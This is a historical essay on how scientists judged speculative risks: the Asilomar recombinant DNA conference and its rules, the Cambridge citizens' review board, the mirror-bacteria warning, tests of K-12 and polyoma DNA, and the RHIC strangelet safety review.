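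That July, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins they did not already make. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. They also asked colleagues to think carefully before putting other animal DNA into bacteria, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. They acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay worthwhile research.

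Many scientists protested, but the moratorium held everywhere, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The sacrifice was limited, since the moratorium covered only some experiments and lasted about seven months. The field was also small, and its leaders had signed. Even so, Cohen and Boyer, who were among the 11 signatories, were giving up work in which they led the world.

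### Four days at Asilomar

About 90 Americans and 60 scientists from 12 other countries received invitations to the February 1975 meeting. An organising committee planned the programme, but Berg settled the final list of invitees himself. Sixteen journalists came on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended, and a few lawyers spoke. Nobody represented laboratory technicians or the people who lived near the laboratories.

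The scientists at Asilomar knew gene splicing well, but many knew little about infection. Zinder said later that year that most of the early researchers had trained in biochemistry or molecular biology. They did not know the usual procedures for avoiding infection themselves, let alone for protecting the public, according to *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010). On the second day, a working group on plasmids presented a long, strict set of proposed rules. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal disease, asked its members to raise their hands if they had experience handling germs that could cause such an epidemic. They admitted, rather sheepishly, that they had too little.

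Anderson thought the risk was being exaggerated. He and a colleague presented experiments suggesting that *E. coli* K-12, the strain most laboratories used, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. K-12 came from a patient in the 1920s and had lived in laboratories ever since. If it could no longer survive in people, the danger would be much smaller. The working group had considered this argument, but Fredrickson says the debate moved too fast for the participants to absorb it. A meeting of specialists largely accepted it two years later. The participants at Asilomar therefore seem to have handled the most relevant evidence poorly, although most of the experts who could have explained it were in the room.

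The discussion worked better on animal viruses. The working group on that subject had not realised it was supposed to bring a draft, so it wrote two pages after dinner on the night before the meeting opened. All its members except Lewis thought most experiments could go ahead under existing rules for moderately risky tumour viruses. Lewis wrote a minority report asking the others to wait for bacteria and viruses that could not survive outside the laboratory. A day later the group issued a new, unanimous report that endorsed both physical barriers and weakened organisms.

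That idea of weakened organisms, called biological containment, was the meeting's best contribution. Ordinary containment depends on walls, filters and careful staff. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, argued for disabling the organisms themselves, so that any that escaped would die. He led a session on how to do this, and a group of virus specialists stayed up that night and drafted a design by morning.

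On the third evening the lawyers told the scientists about negligence and strict liability, and one suggested that the US secretary of labor might end up with authority over their research. Fredrickson writes that this made the participants determined to show they could finish what they had started. The organisers spent the night writing a statement. On the last morning, with a noon deadline, participants argued over the wording while Berg called for a show of hands now and then. When Brenner had asked earlier in the week whether anyone believed the work could be done with no hazard at all, hardly anybody did. But an overwhelming majority agreed that the pause was over and that work should proceed with safeguards.

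Only four or five people voted against the statement as a whole. Two of them, Watson and Cohen, had signed the call for a moratorium. Watson now wanted to end the moratorium without adopting the plasmid group's strict categories. Singer asked what had changed in six months, which was a fair question because there was little new evidence. Cohen objected that he could not support a text whose final wording he had not seen. The vote shows wide agreement among the people Berg had invited. It is weaker evidence that the rules were right, since many participants had the same training and all of them had a reason to finish quickly because lunch was waiting.

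### Containment to match the risk

The organisers published the result that June in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975). Their principle was that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, and they divided experiments into four levels.

| Level of risk | Experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
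| Minimal | Well-understood hazards, expected to be slight | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New combinations that should not make the organism more harmful or change how it lives | No sucking up liquids by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes fine spray |
| Moderate | Combinations that might cause disease or disrupt the environment | Gloves, filters, air pressure that keeps air flowing inwards, and hosts that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
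| High | Organisms that could do severe harm | Air locks, showers, treatment of air and waste, and hosts that have passed rigorous tests |

Experiments with bacteria that already swap genes in nature generally needed only minimal precautions. DNA from warm-blooded animals, especially primates, required moderate containment and a weakened host, because it might contain hidden viruses able to infect people. Scientists had to postpone three kinds of work: copying DNA from highly dangerous germs, copying genes for toxins, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

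The published statement contains no probability, or even a risk bound, for any of these experiments, although its principle sounds like the result of a risk calculation. The plasmid group's report did include calculations of how unlikely K-12 was to become dangerous or to pass on harmful genes, but the organisers conceded that estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first". They published a ranking based on plausible stories about what might go wrong. Laboratories can use a ranking to decide where to be most careful, but not to establish that even the strictest level is strict enough or that the loosest isn't a waste of money.

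The organisers handled this ignorance sensibly in one respect, by making the rules easy to change. They called the risk levels interim assignments and wanted stricter standards at the start, with regular reviews as evidence came in. They also admitted that molecular biologists did not usually study how bacteria survive outside the laboratory, and asked for joint research with people who did. Later experiments suggested that the hazard was smaller than many had feared, and the NIH began to relax the rules substantially at the end of 1978.

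On February 28, 1975, the day after the Asilomar meeting ended, a new NIH advisory committee adopted the provisional version of the statement as interim rules for NIH-funded laboratories. The NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. Universities had to follow them to keep their grants, but private companies did not.

### The questions left out

David Baltimore, an MIT virologist and one of the organisers, told the opening session that the meeting would not discuss the genetic engineering of human beings or military uses of gene splicing. He feared that arguments about ethics and politics would obscure the technical question of safety. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist. Signer offered to talk about eugenics and who should control the direction of research, and was not invited.

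Signer belonged to Science for the People, a left-wing group that grew out of protests against the Vietnam War. On the third day, an open letter from its members circulated in the hall. The signatories, who included molecular biologists, did not believe that the profession could wisely regulate this work alone, and they wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The participants never formally discussed the letter.

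Historians have since criticized the meeting more broadly. Sheldon Krimsky, in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), and Susan Wright, in *Molecular Politics* (1994), argued that the scientists had turned a dispute about the uses and control of a technology into a problem of laboratory containment, which they were well placed to solve and could therefore keep under their own control. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of science at Arizona State University, argued in 2015 that the admiring memory of Asilomar has done further harm by encouraging the idea that scientists should say what the future holds and which of its risks are real, and that everyone else should react afterwards.

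The critics' case is strongest on commercial use. On June 24, 1974, a month before the call for a moratorium that he signed was published, Cohen formally disclosed the gene-splicing method to Stanford as an invention. The university applied for a patent that November, during the pause, naming him and Boyer as the inventors. Yi reports that two weeks before Asilomar, Stanford's licensing manager, Niels Reimers, wrote to an administrator about how it might look to file for a patent while advising other scientists to "go slow". Berg knew of the application and, according to the historian Matthew Cobb, worried that publicity would derail the discussion of safety. At the meeting, Robert Helling, who had worked on the early experiments, asked Cohen about the application, but Cohen would not discuss it.

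Cohen maintained that he would not profit personally and that the money should go to a university rather than to companies. There is no sign that the patent changed his vote or anyone else's, but most participants did not know about it, so they could not take it into account when weighing what he and Boyer said. In April 1976 Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first companies to make drugs by gene splicing. Stanford later claimed it could use its patent to make companies obey the safety rules, but Yi finds little evidence that this worked. In the race to make human insulin, a researcher at Boyer's university used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified as safe.

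The organisers had a better excuse for leaving out biological weapons. The treaty banning them, the Biological Weapons Convention, came into effect on March 26, 1975, only a month after the meeting. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) points out that individual scientists organised Asilomar, whereas nation states made the treaty. The scientists at Asilomar could hardly have enforced a ban on weapons. The Soviet Union had signed the treaty and sent five scientists to Asilomar, but at about the same time it was secretly starting a weapons programme that would use genetic engineering. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) notes that Baltimore has since said natural organisms still make more promising weapons than artificial ones.

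Berg's defence was that the scientists had won the public's trust by drawing attention to the danger themselves, when they had every reason to want to be left alone. He also thought better laboratory safety was one of the meeting's most important results, and Grace adds that it would have been worth having even if recombinant DNA had turned out to be harmless. Baltimore had told the participants that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to. That was true of the biology but, as the lawyers told them, not of the decision about how much danger the public should accept.

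Fredrickson became director of the NIH a few months after Asilomar and issued the 1976 guidelines, so he was also defending his own record. But he proposed a strict test. He wrote that nobody judging Asilomar should count either the absence of the feared disasters or the enormous benefits that followed. This is the right remedy for outcome bias, and it rules out the most popular argument for the meeting as well as the most popular one against it, that the scientists had panicked over nothing. By that test, the insiders did well to raise the alarm and stop work before anyone was hurt, but less well in choosing the participants and the questions themselves. Trust also followed less smoothly than Berg suggested. Fredrickson describes five years of angry hearings, lawsuits and proposed laws.

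### A citizens' court in Cambridge

One of the angriest disputes began in 1976, when Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory for recombinant DNA research. P3 was the second strictest of the four levels of physical containment in the NIH guidelines. The university used a classified advertisement in a local newspaper to announce a public meeting about "renovation", without mentioning recombinant DNA. Some Harvard biologists objected to the plan on safety grounds, and in June a weekly paper ran a cover story about it.

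*Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how the story reached Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge. Vellucci enjoyed fighting Harvard and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking, but he also had serious reasons for concern. His voters lived close to factories and laboratories, and he suspected that his father had died of a disease caught at work. At the city council's first hearing, on June 23, he told the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning that they should spell out their abbreviations (recording in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk*). He asked the dean of Harvard's School of Public Health how he would feel if the laboratory were going up in Brookline, the suburb where the dean lived. The dean conceded that he would sympathize with the mayor's position.

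After a second hearing, on July 7, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments at P3 and P4, the two strictest containment levels, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It later extended the moratorium by three months. It also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

In his letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976), Sullivan explained why he had rejected two obvious choices for who should judge. He thought a panel of supporters, opponents and neutral members would spend its time trying to win over the neutral ones. A panel of scientists would be hard to assemble, he believed, because scientists were already divided and few had open minds. He also thought it unwise to let people with an interest in the experiments control them. So he picked residents from different walks of life,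 including a former mayor, a structural engineer, a nun who worked at a hospital, a public health nurse and a member of a neighbourhood committee. The city's health commissioner chaired the panel.

Some of the Cambridge board's members already knew something about the subject. One was a physician with a specialist qualification in infectious diseases, which most of Asilomar's plasmid group lacked. Another member, Krimsky, taught at Tufts University and sympathised with Science for the People. He later drew on his time on the board when he criticised Asilomar.

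The board could hire consultants, inspect plans for the laboratory and demand reports from the universities' safety committees. Sullivan announced its members on August 6, 1976, and it reported to the health commissioner on December 21. Its members thought of themselves as a citizens' court and wanted proof "beyond all reasonable doubt" that the research would be safe for the city. No biology experiment could literally meet that standard, and in the end they did not insist on it.

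In its report, the Cambridge board let P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some extra safeguards. Like the organisers of Asilomar, its members set aside the philosophical questions about genetic engineering as outside their task. But they did not accept that the decision about risks and benefits belonged to "the inner circles of the scientific establishment". They thought their independence had helped, because they had no reason to worry about the universities losing grants or star researchers.

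The council voted nine to none on February 7, 1977, to make the recommendations law. The Harvard Crimson reported that Vellucci voted for the rules although he had wanted a ban. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required every P3 experiment to use weakened, NIH-certified bacteria. Laboratories had to check the purity of their strains, test new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, and try to detect whether the bacteria had colonised workers' guts. They also had to train staff and report unusual illnesses. Each university's safety committee needed a member from the community, and a new city committee would review all proposals. The ordinance banned work more dangerous than P3. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the city could close their laboratories.

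The board's conclusion was close to what the insiders had already decided, only stricter. The agreement offers some reassurance that the Asilomar approach could survive questioning by people with no stake in the research. It does not independently confirm the science, because the board relied on the same experts and started from the NIH's rules. The board discovered no new hazard, but it showed that lay people could follow the argument well enough to reach a detailed judgment in a few months. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported it, both praised the board's work.

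The rules hindered some research. Baltimore complained to MIT's provost that Cambridge forbade experiments that the NIH allowed: "We need to be cloning now." Some Harvard biologists had to borrow space at MIT or leave town to do their work. Melvin Chalfen, the new health commissioner, was not very sympathetic. He thought that if suitably safe organisms did not exist, the rules gave scientists a reason to create them.

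Cambridge also had to deal with commercial genetic engineering, which Asilomar had left alone. In 1980 Biogen, a new biotechnology company, wanted to open a laboratory there and later to grow bacteria on an industrial scale. The city recalled the board, which learned that many buildings near the site had wooden sewer pipes more than 100 years old that were known to leak into basements. No molecular biologist had mentioned this. Biogen agreed to sterilise its waste before it reached the sewer. In June 1982 one of its technicians mistakenly poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink. The company said the bacteria were harmless, but its president soon took water samples from the drains.

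The residents' knowledge of the pipes resembles the Cumbrian farmers' knowledge of their hills. Laboratory scientists had no particular reason to know about the pipes, through which an organism might reach people. Regulation did not drive the industry away. Biogen's managers preferred Cambridge partly because, as one of them wrote, the battle there had already "been fought", while neighbouring towns might still ban the work. Scheffler counts 90 communities in the Boston area with their own rules by 2024, and the area now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies.

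### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which nobody had yet made. Many of the molecules of life could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Living things use only one form of each. Their proteins consist of left-handed building blocks, and their DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each.

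Kate Adamala and her co-authors argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that a mirror bacterium might be able to infect people, animals and plants while evading most of their defences. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules, which in a mirror bacterium would be reversed. Viruses and microscopic predators also depend on molecular shapes to attack ordinary bacteria, so little might hold a mirror bacterium in check if it got out. They thought that making one was at least a decade away and would need a large investment. They recommended that nobody try, and that funders refuse to pay for the attempt, unless strong new evidence showed that it would be safe.

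Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up after studying the risks. As with Berg, the warning is more credible because she was arguing against her own research, though that doesn't make it correct. The group was also broader than the one that had called for a moratorium in 1974. It included immunologists, ecologists and plant disease specialists as well as people who build cells, so it had much of the expertise that was scarce at Asilomar. It issued its warning long before anyone had a product or a patent to protect.

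The organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference relied on disabled bacteria to make most experiments acceptable. Adamala and her colleagues rejected mirror bacteria even with similar built-in safeguards, because the safeguards might fail or somebody might remove them, and a single escape could be irreversible.

Much of the disagreement is about whether a mirror bacterium could thrive in the wild. Most food in nature has the wrong handedness for it, so it might starve. A technical report of about 300 pages argues in response that some nutrients have no handedness and that these might be enough. Researchers can test parts of the argument, for example by exposing immune cells to mirror-image molecules, but they cannot test all of it without making the organism. The biologists of 1975 faced a milder form of this difficulty, because they could start with weak strains and combinations that looked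 harmless.

Scientists had an early chance to discuss the warning in February 2025, at an event for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar. About 300 people met at the same conference centre for a summit called The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology. The organisers invited historians, ethicists, security specialists and students as well as biologists, and the programme included biological weapons, a topic Baltimore had ruled out in 1975. Participants drew up separate appeals that others could sign, including one against creating mirror life, instead of holding a final vote on a single set of rules.

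Few scientists now defend making a mirror bacterium. The harder question is how early to stop the research that could lead to one. Mirror-image molecules are not alive and cannot reproduce, and they may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Adamala and her co-authors did not want to restrict them. But some of the more complex molecular machinery would be useful for chemistry and would also bring scientists closer to making a mirror cell. At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, scientists discussed at what point the research should stop. Ting Zhu, a biochemist in Hangzhou whose laboratory makes mirror-image enzymes, has argued that fear of the organism should not halt research on the molecules. He knows the chemistry as well as anyone, though he also has the most to lose if the research is stopped early.

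## Laboratory tests of the recombinant DNA hazard

At Asilomar, the biologists matched their precautions to risks they could only guess at. Over the next five years, they and their colleagues measured some of those risks, with mostly reassuring results. They fed laboratory bacteria to volunteers, and they put the DNA of a tumour virus into bacteria to see whether it could still infect mice.

### A chain of steps

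The original fear was that gut bacteria carrying SV40, the monkey virus in Berg's abandoned experiment, would start an epidemic of cancer. Nobody could test that directly, but several things would have to go wrong in turn before it happened. In *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981), the Office of Technology Assessment, or OTA, which advised the US Congress, broke such a disaster into steps. A hazardous gene has to get into a bacterium. The bacterium has to escape, establish itself somewhere and multiply. Then it has to make whatever causes the disease. If each *p* is the chance of one step, given that the earlier ones have happened, then

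chance of harm = *p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × *p*<sub>3</sub> × *p*<sub>4</sub>

The result can't be larger than the smallest of the four numbers, so an experimenter who shows that one step almost never happens doesn't need to know much about the others.

The probability of each step has to be estimated given that the earlier ones have happened, because one circumstance can make several steps more likely together. Antibiotics, for example, kill off the gut's normal bacteria and may leave room for a new strain. The drug company Eli Lilly kept employees who were taking antibiotics out of its recombinant DNA areas until five days after they had finished the course. A survival rate measured in healthy volunteers would have underestimated how well the bacteria could survive in those employees.

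Even if a laboratory bacterium died in the gut, it might first pass its plasmid to a hardier bacterium, which would then carry the added gene. So biologists had to ask whether the laboratory bacterium survived in people, whether it passed on its DNA, and whether that DNA could cause disease.

### Feeding K-12 to people

In 1975 the British bacteriologists Ephraim Anderson, who had challenged the plasmid group at Asilomar, and H. Williams Smith each published a study in *Nature* in which people swallowed *E. coli* K-12, the standard laboratory strain. The bacteria survived only days in the gut and seldom passed plasmids to the bacteria already living there.

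These studies were small. If K-12 fails to settle in any of ten people, one can be 95% confident only that it would settle in fewer than about one person in four. But the case for K-12 also rested on microbiologists' knowledge that it was a feeble strain that had spent half a century in laboratories. Later experience supported their view. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Final Risk Assessment of Escherichia coli K-12 Derivatives* (1997) describes K-12 as "debilitated", with poor survival in the environment and a history of safe commercial use.

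For riskier experiments, the NIH required a strain even weaker than ordinary K-12. Talbot explains in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983) that biologists altered K-12 so that it needed nutrients that are scarce in nature and was sensitive to sunlight and bile acids. On average, only one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to survive outside the laboratory, according to the National Library of Medicine. Biologists can check a figure like that in the laboratory because a small flask holds billions of bacteria.

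Researchers at Tufts University tested the disabled strains in mice and in volunteers, and Stuart Levy found that they survived in people better than expected. Opponents of looser rules emphasized this finding. It showed that survival rates measured in a flask could underestimate survival in the human gut, though it was not evidence that the strains caused disease.

### What the infection specialists added

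In June 1977, 45 experts in infectious disease and microbiology met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether K-12 could become dangerous. They had the knowledge of infection that most of the gene splicers at Asilomar lacked.

The specialists mainly contributed an understanding of how hard it is for a bacterium to cause an epidemic. It has to reach a host, take hold, withstand the body's defences, do damage and then spread to somebody else. *Darwin Pasteur and the Andromeda Strain*, a February 1977 essay in the Harvard Crimson, made a similar case to general readers, pointing out that only a tiny fraction of bacterial species cause disease and that those species differ from one another in several distinct traits. A specialist in infection would expect K-12 with one added gene to lack nearly everything else it needed to be dangerous, whereas a molecular biologist who thinks mainly about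 genes may worry that one dangerous gene is enough.

Researchers had also tried to make K-12 harmful by using older genetic methods to give it genes that help other bacteria cause disease, but it had remained harmless. OTA reports that the meeting reached this conclusion and two others, that K-12 does not flourish in the human gut and that nobody had shown that the permitted plasmids spread from K-12 to other gut *E. coli*.

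These conclusions differ in strength. Evidence from people and animals supported the one about survival. The failed attempts to make K-12 harmful are also good evidence, but only about the disease-causing genes that biologists already knew. The conclusion about plasmids is based only on nobody having seen them spread, so its strength depends on how much people had looked. Talbot, an NIH official, later summarised Falmouth as a consensus that K-12 is harmless and that recombinant DNA cannot turn it into a pathogen. His summary is simpler than the meeting's conclusions and leaves out the possibility that a hardier bacterium could pick up the plasmid.

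Even so, the Falmouth meeting is a good example of how experts from adjacent fields can help assess a risk. They brought knowledge from outside gene splicing, and it reduced the estimated risk by more than further discussion among gene splicers could have.

### Doomsday calculations

Scientists could assess some fears by calculation alone. Critics quoted in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977) worried about *E. coli* "churning out insulin in our guts", which might upset the body's hormones. At a workshop in April 1980, scientists calculated how much insulin the bacteria could make. They used the method of the Los Alamos ignition report, making every assumption more pessimistic than they believed was realistic.

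One calculation assumed that insulin-making *E. coli* K-12 had escaped, been swallowed, and replaced all the normal *E. coli* in a person's gut. It also assumed that the bacteria devoted 30% of their protein production to the precursor of insulin and that the body absorbed all of it, although proteins hardly pass through the gut wall. The total was 30 micrograms, or 0.6 units. A healthy person makes 25 to 30 units a day, so the bacteria would add about 2%.

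The same method gave a more worrying result for interferon, a protein that doctors were trying against cancer. Bacteria might release about 70 micrograms of it, as much as the largest daily dose then in use. Nobody knew what long exposure to that amount would do, and OTA expected that experiments with highly productive strains would need monitoring. The interferon result makes the insulin result more convincing because it shows that the method didn't always give reassuring answers.

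### A mouse virus as the worst case

None of this settled the fear about tumour viruses that had started the dispute. Mark Israel, Hardy Chan, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH used polyoma, a virus that naturally infects mice, to test whether that fear was justified, and published their results in *Science* in 1979.

The experimenters wanted a virus that would cause harm if any virus could, so they chose polyoma, the most infective tumour virus known for hamsters. OTA notes that just a few molecules of its DNA could cause tumours when injected directly. If polyoma became harmless inside *E. coli*, weaker tumour viruses probably would too. Polyoma also had the advantage over SV40 that it was not known to infect people.

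The four researchers put the virus's complete DNA into *E. coli*. One study used plasmids to carry the DNA, and a companion study led by Chan used a phage, a virus that infects only bacteria. The researchers gave the phage preparations to mice by mouth and by injection, and tested them on mouse cells in dishes.

| What the animals received | Result |
|---|---|
| *E. coli* carrying polyoma DNA | No tumours |
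| Phage, or its purified DNA, with one copy of the polyoma DNA | No infection |
| Phage, or its purified DNA, with two joined copies, by injection | Some infection, but at least 10 million times less than from polyoma itself |
| Any of the phage preparations, by mouth | No infection detected |

The double copies were the main exception. Polyoma's DNA is a closed loop, which biologists have to cut open to splice it into a carrier, so a single copy has a break in it. When two copies lie end to end, the whole sequence runs unbroken across the join. An animal's cells can occasionally cut out that sequence and close it into a working loop, which probably explains the exception.

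Purified DNA produced other exceptions. A footnote in OTA's account of the plasmid study reports that some combinations of free plasmid and tumour-virus DNA did cause infections. *A cloned polyoma DNA fragment representing the 5' half of the early gene region is oncogenic* describes plasmids that carried only part of the virus and still produced tumours in newborn hamsters. In *Transformation of rat embryo fibroblasts by cloned polyoma virus DNA fragments*, plasmids grown in a disabled strain of *E. coli* made rat cells in a dish behave like cancer cells. A fragment of a virus cannot make new virus, so a test for infection would not detect it, even though it can still cause cancer. However, these experimenters applied the DNA directly to animals or cells, without needing a living bacterium to deliver it.

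### Two readings of the same mice

Most specialists found the polyoma results strongly reassuring. A workshop on viruses in January 1978 had already concluded that a virus was probably less dangerous inside a bacterium than on its own. Critics drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the mouse results. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon discussed the exceptions in a December 1979 article in *Nature*, which opponents of looser rules cited as a sign that the hazard was real.

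Supporters compared the spliced DNA with the virus itself and found it at least 10 million times less infectious. Critics' baseline was ordinary *E. coli*, which cannot give a mouse polyoma at all, so by that comparison gene splicing had opened a new route for infection, however narrow. The supporters' comparison is more useful for polyoma, because mice already catch the virus from each other and a route 10 million times weaker adds almost nothing. The critics would have a better case if the virus were one that people never normally encounter.

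Critics also objected that there might be "something special" about polyoma, and at one meeting of the NIH's advisory committee somebody proposed testing several more viruses. OTA asked how many would be enough. However many were tested, a critic could still suspect one that hadn't been. There was a little evidence from elsewhere. *Cloning of cauliflower mosaic virus (CLMV) DNA in Escherichia coli* (Szeto, Hamer and colleagues, 1977) had reported that a plasmid containing a plant virus did not infect test plants.

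Testing the explanation would have been more useful than adding to the list of tests. If single copies fail to infect because the loop of viral DNA is broken, biologists can look for viruses whose DNA would still work after being cut, and can treat double copies with more care. The exceptions were the most informative part of the experiment because they suggested which combinations to worry about.

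### Relaxing the rules

The NIH issued its first major revision of the guidelines on December 22, 1978. It lowered the containment required for most experiments and exempted the least worrying ones. Talbot describes a long public process before the revision, in which the agency mailed a 136-page proposal to more than 2,500 people, received 170 responses and held a hearing.

The polyoma papers came out a few months later. NIH scientists had done the work, so officials may well have known the results, but the published case for the revision relied mostly on the Falmouth workshop, the later workshops and the absence of accidents. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* gives the lack of harmful effects as the reason for easing the rules on *E. coli*.

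The safety record was thin at first. By about the end of 1977, scientists had carried out some 250 investigations with no sign of harm, which showed only that the chance of harm per investigation was no more than about 1.2%. A slow or mild illness might also have gone unnoticed, because the guidelines let each institution decide whether to monitor its workers' health. By 1983, thousands of laboratories had copied millions of spliced DNA molecules with no demonstrated hazard. The NIH had paid for some tests since 1975, but it did not publish its formal plan for assessing the risks until 1979, after the first big relaxation of the guidelines.

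Researchers also found that genes from animals and plants are built differently from bacterial genes, often with extra stretches of DNA in the middle, so a bacterium is unlikely to make their products by accident. This made random splicing look much safer. The finding was less reassuring about the work of companies that were redesigning human genes so that bacteria could use them.

After 1978 the NIH revised its guidelines about every three months. By 1981 around 85% of permitted experiments needed only the lowest level of containment, and about 97% no longer needed federal registration or review. This saved a great deal of paperwork, but reviewers did sometimes catch problems. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) mentions an application that omitted the fact that the species supplying the DNA could make a potent nerve toxin. The NIH continued to prohibit some experiments, including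 splicing genes for such toxins.

The relaxation was reasonable for K-12, which scientists used in about 80% of the experiments the guidelines covered. The evidence was much less informative about other bacteria or yeast, and it could not rule out every dangerous pathway. OTA observed that nobody can show that recombinant DNA will never cause harm, only that particular harms are unlikely, and left it to the political process to decide how much uncertainty to accept.

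Fredrickson recounts in his memoir that, in 1980 and 1981, organisers of Asilomar who had earlier asked for caution were among those who wanted to make the remaining rules voluntary. He kept the rules mandatory while continuing to loosen them. In the book's foreword, LeRoy Walters, a former member of the advisory committee, estimates that the episode delayed research by two or three years at most.

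### Which worst cases can be tested

Testing whether an organism is dangerous can require researchers to make it. The polyoma experiment was acceptable because the worst likely outcome was minor. If the bacteria had escaped and proved infectious, they would have given mice a virus that mice already carry. The researchers also had good containment. In 1977 Time described the sealed trailer at the NIH where "worst case" experiments were due to begin that summer. It stood behind barbed wire and had airlocks, showers and cabinets that workers could reach into only through attached gloves.

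An experiment with SV40 in human volunteers would have answered the original question more directly, but it would have risked causing the harm being studied. The researchers used mice and a mouse virus instead, which was safer but somewhat less relevant. This approach works only when the substitute is similar enough to the suspected hazard to be informative and its effects would stay limited if the test went badly. Before the Trinity test, physicists had no such substitute for checking whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and mirror bacteria present the same problem.

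Precautions can also make it harder to find out whether they are necessary. Fredrickson complains that the Asilomar rules "paradoxically hobbled" the study of the actual risks by restricting the experiments that would have measured them. Keeping the high-containment laboratory at Frederick, Maryland, ready for such work cost $200,000 to $250,000 a year.

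## Evidence from the Moon and stars: strangelets at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider

Biologists could test a tumour virus on mice because the worst likely result was sick mice. Physicists had no similarly safe way to test whether a collider might destroy the Earth, so they looked for places where nature had already produced similar collisions and checked that those places had survived. This is the cosmic-ray argument, named after the fast nuclei that travel through space and strike objects in their path.

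The argument is older than RHIC. In January 1978, a committee in Berkeley, California, spent a day and a half discussing whether the Bevalac accelerator there might create a superdense form of matter that would absorb everything around it. The committee reasoned that cosmic rays had struck the Moon at similar energies for billions of years without any such result. Joseph Kapusta, who was a graduate student at Berkeley at the time, reprints the committee's one-page position paper in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*. Few physicists saw the position paper, and when Kapusta later asked the laboratory for a copy, its director's office could not find one.

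### A question from a reader

In March 1999 *Scientific American* described RHIC, which was about to smash gold nuclei together to recreate the hot matter that existed just after the Big Bang. A reader named Walter Wagner wrote to ask whether it might make a small black hole. Frank Wilczek, a physicist who later won a Nobel Prize, dismissed that idea in the July issue but wrote that RHIC might produce strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing strange quarks. One might worry, he said, that a strangelet would convert ordinary matter into more of itself, like "ice-9", a substance in a Kurt Vonnegut novel that freezes the world's oceans. Wilczek called such a disaster "not plausible", but on July 18 the London *Sunday Times* ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth".

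By then Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, had appointed a committee to look into it. The members were Wilczek, Wit Busza and Robert Jaffe of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Jack Sandweiss of Yale. Jaffe told a student newspaper that when someone raises an "absurd" safety question, a director can either ignore it and damage the laboratory's reputation or answer it and make it look serious. Johnson concludes that Brookhaven saw the matter mainly as a public relations problem. He seems right about the motive for the review, but an insider had raised the hazard in print without being asked about it, in response to Wagner's letter about a less plausible danger.

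### What a disaster would require

Protons and neutrons consist of up and down quarks. Strange quarks are heavier and normally decay into lighter ones. But identical quarks cannot share the same state, so in very dense matter some have to occupy high-energy states, and turning a few of them into strange quarks can lower the total energy. In 1984 the theorist Edward Witten suggested that the resulting "strange matter" might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. Nuclei would not change into it on their own, because many quarks would have to change at once.

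Busza, Jaffe and colleagues (1999), in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, listed four conditions that would all have to hold before a collider could be dangerous, and gave reasons to doubt each of them:

1. Strange matter is stable in bulk. Searches had found none anywhere, and rough calculations made stability unlikely but not impossible.
2. Very small lumps of it last long enough to do harm. Two gold nuclei contain only about 400 protons and neutrons between them, and surface effects should make small lumps unstable.
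3. A collision can make such a lump. Strangelets would be cold, weakly bound objects, and the collision is about ten times too hot for them.
4. The lump has a negative electric charge. Strange quarks are heavy, so there should be slightly fewer of them than of the others, which leaves a positive charge.

A strangelet's charge matters because nuclei are positive. A negative strangelet would attract a nucleus, absorb it, take in electrons until it was negative again, and repeat. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999), by the CERN theorists Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, describes how such a strangelet might sink to the centre of the Earth and eventually leave a ball about 100 metres in radius with roughly the mass of the planet. A positive strangelet would repel nuclei and gather a cloud of electrons, forming something like an unusual atom.

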